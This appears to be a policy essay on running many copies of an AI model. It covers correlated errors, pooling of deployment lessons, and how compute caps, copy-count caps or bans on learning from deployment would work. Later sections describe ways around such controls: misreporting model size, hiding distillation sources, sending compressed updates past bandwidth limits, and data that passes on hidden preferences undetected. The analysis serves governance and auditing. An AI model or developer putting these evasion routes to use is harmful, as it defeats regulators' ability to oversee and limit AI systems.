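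The warning from these results applies most directly to shared notes and unchecked conversations. If one copy writes down a mistaken rule and 99 others repeat it in their records, a training system could count one observation as a hundred. The results don't show that copies should avoid frequent updates in general, because the people in this model receive no new evidence after the start, whereas a copy that writes software can learn every day whether its code works.

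Pooling can help or hurt learning, even in a very simple system. Ariosto, Garnier-Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous and Collective Learning in a Minimal Agent-Environment Model*, studied programs that sort data into two categories without ever seeing the right answers. Each program trained on labels that it or other programs had assigned. When the data were noisy, programs that pooled their labels could find the true categories even where no single program could. When the data were clean, pooling sometimes prevented learning that a program could have managed alone, because the programs started with different random weights and gave one another contradictory labels. Copies of a trained model start with the same weights, so they should have less trouble with contradictions of this kind. Their more likely problem is agreeing on the same mistake.

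### Why 10,000 copies can count as ten

When people vote on an answer, their mistakes partly cancel out if they make different ones. Copies of one model often make the same ones. Error correlation, written ρ, measures this on a scale where 0 means that the copies' mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. If every pair of copies has the same correlation, the number of independent opinions that N copies are worth is

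N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would change if one repeated the exercise. With N independent opinions, the variance of the average is 1/N of the variance of a single opinion. A correlation of ρ between opinions multiplies this by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so the average is only as reliable as one from a smaller independent group.

| Copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
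|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.0 |

Voting cancels out the copies' random errors but not any misconception in their shared weights. If the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, a vote among any number of copies is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent opinions. For example, if each copy is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 10,000 independent copies would almost certainly be right, but with a correlation of 0.1 the majority would be right only about 74 percent of the time.

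Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, measured the correlation between copies of two small versions of the language model Qwen2.5. Copies of the smaller version had a correlation of 0.58 on arithmetic questions, so under the formula any number of them would be worth at most 1.7 independent opinions. The larger version was usually more accurate, but the correlation between its copies ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across arithmetic, logic and counting. When Ferreira removed the randomness from how the models chose words, the correlation was exactly 1.

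Leading models are far larger, so these figures may not apply to them. The figures also don't show how copies compare with people, because Ferreira didn't test people on the same questions. People's mistakes are correlated too, since some questions are hard for everyone.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

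Open-ended answers can be just as similar. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. A large team of copies might therefore produce thousands of proposals but only a few distinct ideas.

### Can developers make the copies different?

Copies of a model start out identical, but a developer can make them differ by giving them different instructions, roles or training data, or by making their choice of words more random.

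Ferreira tested added randomness on the smaller model. Raising it lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.37, which raised the limit on independent opinions from about 1.2 to 2.7, but it also made each copy less accurate. At the highest setting, a single copy was right 47 percent of the time, while a vote among many copies was right 63 percent of the time. The correct answer could win without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered among many possibilities. A single copy scored about 63 percent at a more ordinary setting, so in this case the extra variety mostly made up for the lost accuracy.

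Better instructions can make a model's ideas more varied without simply adding noise. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch asked GPT-4 to suggest products that college students might buy for less than $50. With ordinary instructions, its ideas were less varied than those from groups of people. When they told it to work through the task in steps, its ideas were nearly as varied as the groups'. This is good evidence that a prompt can draw out ideas a model would otherwise rarely mention, but weaker evidence about errors, because a model can describe many different products while holding one mistaken belief about what students want.

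Giving copies different roles could help with a problem like the virus experiment. If the model prefers path A, the developer can tell half the teams to start with path B. But someone has to know that path B exists, or at least tell some copies to reject the obvious path. Groups of people often get this variety without planning it, because their members grew up in different places and have different training and interests.

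Copies trained on separate experience should differ more deeply, because their weights would differ. Kim and colleagues found that models trained separately by different companies still made many of the same mistakes, which suggests a limit to this effect. But those companies may have used much of the same public text. The training data from a year of work in a hospital would overlap less with the data from a year in a shipyard.

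Pooling then tends to remove these differences. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* borrows a measure from genetics, effective population size, which is the size a population behaves as if it had. This can fall well below the actual number of people when many of them learn from one teacher. Sending one set of weights to every copy is an extreme case. Each copy gains what the update contains but loses any useful habit of its own that the update left out.

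A developer could keep several versions of a model and train them on the same pooled records without merging their weights, much as scientists in rival laboratories read the same journals. The versions could share evidence and still disagree about what it meant. The developer would have to pay for several training runs, and learning from the same records might gradually make the versions more alike. The developer could slow this by giving each version some experience that the others never see, but each would then miss some useful lessons.

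### Sharing observations is different from voting

The formula for independent opinions applies when copies answer the same question. Copies that pool experience have often seen different things. Ten thousand copies asked to diagnose one patient may be worth only ten independent opinions, but if each copy treats a different patient, their records still cover 10,000 patients, however correlated their errors are.

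Correlation still affects what the copies notice in those cases. If a model cannot recognize half of the useful lessons in its work, however often they occur, ten thousand copies will miss the same half as one copy. If ten people each miss half of the lessons independently, all ten will miss only one lesson in 1,024. The difference would be smaller in practice because real people share many blind spots. It would also shrink if the copies kept full records of their work, because a person or a later model could find the missed lessons in those records.

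Ferreira's experiments also show that voting can't replace the exchange of information. In one task, the clues were in documents too long for any one copy to hold in memory. No copy could answer alone, so a vote would only have counted guesses, and the copies had to pass the clues to one another. Once it had about three facts to pass on, the smaller model relayed them correctly less than half the time, while the larger one stayed above half with as many as ten. Even the larger model didn't reliably solve the whole task, because the messages grew long and the answer changed as the copies passed it along.

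When all the copies had the same information, discussion didn't help. On 60 arithmetic questions, a vote among the copies was right 52 percent of the time, while three popular methods in which copies debate or revise one another's answers were each right 50 percent of the time with the same budget. The difference is small enough to be chance. Communication is therefore most promising when copies know different things, as in the earlier experiment with agents that shared lessons about websites.

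Running many copies helps much more when someone can check the answers than when the copies vote. Suppose the quality of the copies' attempts follows a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts. The best of 10,000 attempts will on average be about 3.7 standard deviations (a common measure of spread) above the mean, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten independent attempts. If the copies voted instead, 10,000 of them would do no better than ten independent voters.

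Copies should have their greatest advantage over human groups in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can pick out one good attempt among thousands of similar failures. The other copies can then use that exact solution. In fields where the only check is whether other copies agree, a few people with different backgrounds may find errors that a million copies would miss.

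## What would a cap on compute or copies restrain?

A cap on computation limits copies only indirectly, because the number it allows depends on the model's size, its speed and how much input it processes. Aguirre's inference cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second could allow between about ten thousand and several million copies of a leading model.

### Turning computation into copies

Running a model takes about two operations per token for each weight it uses, one multiplication and one addition. Many models use only some of their weights for any one token. If C is the permitted rate of computation, N the number of weights used per token and s the speed in tokens per second, the number of copies is

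C / (2Ns)

A model that uses 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a copy writing 100 tokens a second needs 2 × 10¹³ operations per second. The cap would allow 5 million of these copies. The table shows how the number of copies changes with model size and writing speed.

| Weights used per token | Tokens per second | Copies at 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 20 | 25 million |
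| 100 billion | 100 | 5 million |
| 100 billion | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 300 billion | 100 | 1.7 million |
| 1.3 trillion | 100 | 380,000 |

The last row uses the estimate in Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* for the largest model of 2026.

These figures leave out the text that a copy reads, and they assume that the chips calculate without pause, though real chips spend much of their time moving data. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast current hardware can run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. About 139 racks of 72 Nvidia chips would reach the cap. If each request involved reading 8,000 tokens and writing 1,000, the racks could write about 56 million tokens a second, enough for at most 560,000 copies at 100 tokens a second. Agents often read much more. If each request involved reading 128,000 tokens, output would fall about 40-fold,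 leaving enough for 14,000 copies.

Models also do better on many tasks if they reason for longer before answering. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Five million copies could keep running under the cap, but they would finish only as many tasks as 50,000 did before.

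Longer reasoning can also make a weaker model more capable. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much computation per answer. The cap would still allow about 500 such copies to work at the original pace. That would be a small workforce, but it could be enough to help someone with a few dangerous tasks, such as designing a weapon.

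The number of copies also differs from the number of workers they could replace. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that a person thinks through the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in a working day. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second around the clock produces 8.6 million a day, which matches the output of 36 people. But GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of software tasks, so by that measure the same copy would equal 1 to 11 people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers on tasks its models could already do, though the number could be from 400,000 to 300 million.

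### The caps and the computers of 2026

Aguirre's inference cap is well below the capacity of the largest data centers. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, according to *My picture of the present in AI*, so 50,000 of them would reach the cap. At 16-bit precision the chip does about half as many, so the law would have to specify the precision.

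Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center was due to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, which is 22 times the cap. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024. By November 2026, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic had overtaken Colossus 2 in electrical power, with 1,037 megawatts compared with 946, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

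It also matters whether the cap applies to what chips could do or what they actually do. Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers assumed that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s. At full speed, those chips would exceed the cap almost tenfold. But the estimate also assumed that they ran at only 5 to 30 percent of full capacity, or about 10²⁵ operations a day, which is 16 percent over the cap. OpenAI has grown since then, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts its total at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, about half of them for running models.

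The cap of 10²⁷ operations on total computation is closer to the size of current training runs. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run. Nesov estimates that the largest model of 2026 took 1.3 × 10²⁷, slightly over the limit, and that one in 2028 will take 2 × 10²⁸.

### What counts as one system

Aguirre proposes using what he calls a compute causal graph to decide which computations belong together. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* defines it as the set of all computations that could have changed a given output. The graph includes the calculations that produced the output, the model's training and the preparation of its training data. If another model wrote some of that data, its computation counts too. The graph extends back to the point where a person made a significant change to the input.

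Suppose copy A summarizes a contract and copy B uses the summary to write a letter, while copy C helps a different customer. The graph for the letter includes A's work, B's work and the model's training, but not C's work, because nothing C did could have changed the letter.

Copies that never exchange anything would therefore count separately. In the earlier example, each one uses a five-millionth of the permitted rate, so a company could run a billion of them without breaking the cap. Epoch AI said in October 2026 that the computing power that companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If those agents exchanged nothing, a cap defined this way would restrain none of them.

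But the appendix also suggests a simpler approximation, the total speed of the cluster that runs the model. A cluster that serves millions of unrelated customers would then count as one system. The exact definition and the approximation lead to opposite results for an ordinary chatbot service, so lawmakers would have to choose between them. The approximation is much easier to measure and would actually limit the number of copies.

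When a developer pools what the copies did by training shared weights on it, the copies become part of the same graph, because each copy's work could have changed every later answer. Their computation would then count toward the limit of 10²⁷ operations. Running the copies at the maximum rate would reach that limit in 116 days, as calculated earlier for continuous training, or in 58 days if the original training had already used half of it.

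This is an inference from Aguirre's definitions, because the appendix doesn't cover copies that learn while in use. Its closest example is a distilled model, whose total compute includes the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from.

Pooling on a smaller scale could continue for much longer. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model that uses a trillion weights per token each handle a million tokens a day, and the developer trains on all of those tokens. Running the copies takes 2 × 10²² operations a day, and training takes 6 × 10²². At that rate, half of the limit would last about 17 years. The cap on total computation would therefore restrain a developer that learned from millions of busy copies far more than one that learned from a modest sample.

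The result also depends on what people do with the records. If a program picks the best 1 percent for training, the other 99 percent should still count, since a change in any of them could have altered the choice. But Aguirre exempts trial models that a developer discards based on human judgment, and a company might request the same exemption for records. If a lawyer rewrites a copy's draft and the developer trains on the revised version, the lawyer's changes might also be significant enough to end the chain. Many of the most useful workplace records contain such corrections, so a generous reading of "significant" could exempt much of what copies learn at work.

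Existing law offers little guidance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training computation. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to Aguirre's approach because it counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. But it counts only computation done before deployment, so it might not cover learning during use unless regulators treated every update as a new deployment.

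A cap on the number of copies would also have to define what counts as a copy. Epoch AI calculates that one rack running Kimi K2.6 works most efficiently with about 870 conversations at once, all using the same loaded set of weights. A limit of 1,000 copies could therefore allow 1,000 conversations if each conversation counts as a copy, or about 870,000 if each loaded set of weights does. The number of copies also changes from moment to moment. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, notes that a single agent session can launch a burst of short-lived helpers, each with its own context.

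### How the rules compare

A hypothetical company runs a million copies of a model, each using 2 × 10¹³ operations per second. One government limits it to 10,000 copies. Another limits all its copies together to 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, enough for 10,000 at their present size and speed. A third allows any number of copies but forbids training on what they do in use. The table shows the effects of each rule during the first month, using the earlier example of a job with common, uncommon and rare lessons.

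| Rule | Work done | Different lessons found | Speed of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count cap | 1% as much, if each copy works as before | 20,050 instead of 642,221 | Unchanged |
| Inference cap | 1% as much, until the model becomes cheaper to run | 20,050 instead of 642,221 | Unchanged |
| Ban on learning from deployment | Unchanged | 642,221, but none reach the weights | Unchanged for notes |

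The two caps reduce the number of lessons by 97 percent, but almost all of the lost lessons are rare, and 10,000 copies could find as many in 100 months, a little over eight years. The caps therefore mainly delay learning, though they prevent it for rare lessons that go out of date before the copies find them.

Neither cap slows the spread of a lesson once one copy has learned it. The developer could retrain the model just as often, and sending new weights to 10,000 copies is easier than sending them to a million. If a government's main worry were that a model would change faster than inspectors could test it, the government would have to limit how often the developer updated the weights.

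A ban on learning from deployment would still permit practice inside a data center, which Ord thinks could lead to rapid improvement. A developer could let a model reason for a long time, train a new version to give equally good answers without the extra reasoning, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, playing 29 million games against itself in 40 days. By the end it played at a professional level even without searching ahead. In October 2025 Ord noted that no laboratory had yet been seen to succeed with this method for language models. Compute counted using the causal graph would include all of this practice.

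### Ways around the rules

A cap on the number of copies gives companies a reason to make each copy do more. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. A cap of a million copies would not reduce that company's AI workforce.

The copies the company gave up might also be the least useful. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* says that limits on how much of the work can be done in parallel could slow progress even with millions of automated researchers. If a project's steps have to happen in order, one copy working ten times as fast is more useful than ten working at once.

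Memory also limits how fast a model can write, because the chips must read its weights from memory to write a token, and this takes longer for a larger model. Nesov assumes that developers want future models to write about 60 to 80 tokens a second when he estimates how big those models could be. A cap on the number of copies would therefore restrict the largest models more than small, fast ones, at least until memory improves. By Nesov's figures, Nvidia's Rubin chips can read their whole memory almost three times as fast as the GB300 chips that preceded them.

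Companies can get around an inference cap by reducing the compute each copy needs. The capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The same number of operations per second could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If that growth continued for five years, a fixed cap would allow about 17 times as many copies as at the start.

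Better training methods weaken the cap on total computation in a similar way. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling training computation every nine months. At that rate, developers in five years could match a model trained today with 10²⁷ operations by using about 10²⁵. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limits to compensate, but the agency would first have to learn of the improvements, which companies might keep secret.

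Distillation also reduces the compute needed to run a model. If a student model has a tenth of the weights, a company can run ten times as many copies at the same total rate of computation. Aguirre's accounting does restrain this, because it counts the teacher's operations toward the student's total. If the teacher has used 10²⁷ operations, any student would exceed the limit, even a small and fairly weak one. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to hide where a student's training data came from.

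If a company split into ten firms, each would get its own allowance. Firms that pooled what their copies learned would still count as one system under the causal graph, so to keep separate allowances they would have to stop pooling or hide it. A rule that covered only the leading developers would also miss most of the world's AI chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

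A ban on learning from deployment doesn't weaken as chips and algorithms improve, but information from deployment can still spread in other ways. Copies can share notes unless the ban also covers that. Developers train on public text, which includes text that copies helped customers write. An engineer could also read about a copy's mistakes at a bank and design a practice task that teaches the same lesson. The task would contain no customer data, but the developer would still have learned from deployment. Forbidding this would stop companies from fixing their products.

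### What inspectors could check

A meter in a chip could record how many operations it performed, which is most of what an inference cap requires. Under Aguirre's plan, any fast-linked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second, or only about 500 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" that received data on the cluster's use. Aguirre expects software updates to handle many of the requirements on existing chips, but thinks lasting solutions will need new chip designs. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the AI Futures Project's international plan, concedes that software for halting chips remotely might not be ready in time.

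The same number of operations could come from training a model, serving a million customers or running one very large project, so a count of operations doesn't show what they were for. To estimate the number of copies, an inspector would also have to know the model's size and speed. If a company claimed that its model used ten times as many weights as it did, the company would appear to be running a tenth of the actual number of copies.

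Limits on the connections between chips can stop copies at different sites from averaging gradients at every step, but they do much less to prevent occasional pooling. Suppose a regulator limits the connection between two sites to one megabyte per second. The table shows how long it would take to send what 10,000 copies of a trillion-weight model learned in a day.

| What the copies send | Size | Time |
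|---|---|---|
| One full weight update | 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| The same update, compressed as in the Covenant project | 14 gigabytes | 4 hours |
| A million tokens of text from every copy | 40 gigabytes | 11 hours |
| One 500-word note from every copy | 30 megabytes | 30 seconds |

The limit would prevent a company from sending a full update every day but not a compressed one, and it would hardly affect text. Occasional averaging, as in DiLoCo, was designed for slow connections. But training across distant sites is still hard at the largest scale. According to Astral Codex Ten, the biggest decentralized run so far was only about 0.1 percent the size of a leading model's training run.

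Network limits restrain ordinary deployment even less, because copies that serve different customers don't need to communicate. Ord expects companies to spread this work over many smaller sites, which would make it harder for governments to track the companies' activities by watching the largest data centers.

Only people or software with access to the company's systems could check whether it was obeying a ban on learning from deployment. The AI Futures Project suggests auditors with the same access as employees, and points to METR, an independent evaluator that already has such access at Anthropic. The project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient within one country if penalties were harsh enough.

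Auditors could check a random sample of the training data instead of reading all of it. If one in a thousand training examples came from customers, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But the auditors would have to recognize a customer example, perhaps by comparing the sample with records of what the copies did. A person would need about 500,000 hours to read one day's records from 10,000 copies that each handled a million tokens that day. AI auditors could do the comparison, and the AI Futures Project notes that operators could wipe these AIs' memories afterward to protect customers' privacy.

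Requiring companies to delete the records would be simpler. The AI Futures Project's international plan would forbid consumer AI services from keeping users' data, according to Astral Codex Ten. Auditors could then look for stored conversations instead of tracing each training example to its source. But users would lose features that depend on memory, and developers would find it harder to investigate accidents and misuse.

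Even auditors with full access couldn't tell what an engineer had learned from reading about a copy's mistakes. They might also approve data that taught more than it appeared to, like the number sequences that passed on a preference for owls. And they couldn't inspect a company whose chips they didn't know about. Epoch AI's records of large data centers, described in *Largest AI Data Center*, cover about 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. Together, the rest could do about 300 times as many operations per second as Aguirre's inference cap allows. Most are probably in ordinary commercial use, and chipmakers and governments know more about them than Epoch does, but a regulator would need a much more complete list.

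Some of the paperwork a cap would need already exists. Astral Codex Ten reports that US rules from January 2026 require chipmakers to verify who their customers are and how securely those customers store the chips. The essay describes the rules as part of a policy for selling certain chips to China.

### Testing a rule before relying on it

The AI Futures Project recommends testing such rules, or at least the methods for checking compliance, before governments need them. A useful trial would measure whether a rule reduced what it was meant to and whether inspectors detected violations.

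To test a cap, a company could apply it to half of its chips for a year and leave the other half uncapped. Engineers on both sides would try to get as much work done as they could, and those under the cap could use any legal method, such as faster copies, smaller models or better software. If a cap on copies cut their number by 90 percent but the amount of finished work by only 20 percent, it would have failed as a limit on the workforce. The trial would also show how quickly the cap lost its effect as models became more efficient.

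To test a ban on learning from deployment, the developer could plant harmless invented facts in the work of a few copies, such as the error code of a machine that doesn't exist or an unusual rule at a fictional bank. After the developer had improved the model by permitted means, examiners would question the new version with its notes and search tools turned off. If it knew the invented facts, information from deployment had reached its weights. Questioning it again with the notes turned on would show how much the copies could still share without training.

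A separate team inside the company would secretly try to break the rules. In some weeks it might mix customers' records into the training data, send a compressed update to another site or report a false model size. In other weeks it would do nothing, so that the trial also measured false alarms. The auditors would have to catch many violations to show that they are reliable, because auditors who catch only 90 percent of violations would still have almost a 5 percent chance of catching 29 in a row.

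The hardest part to test is whether inspectors can find undeclared chips. A government could rent several thousand through a chain of intermediaries, run copies of the model on them and measure how long the inspectors took to notice.
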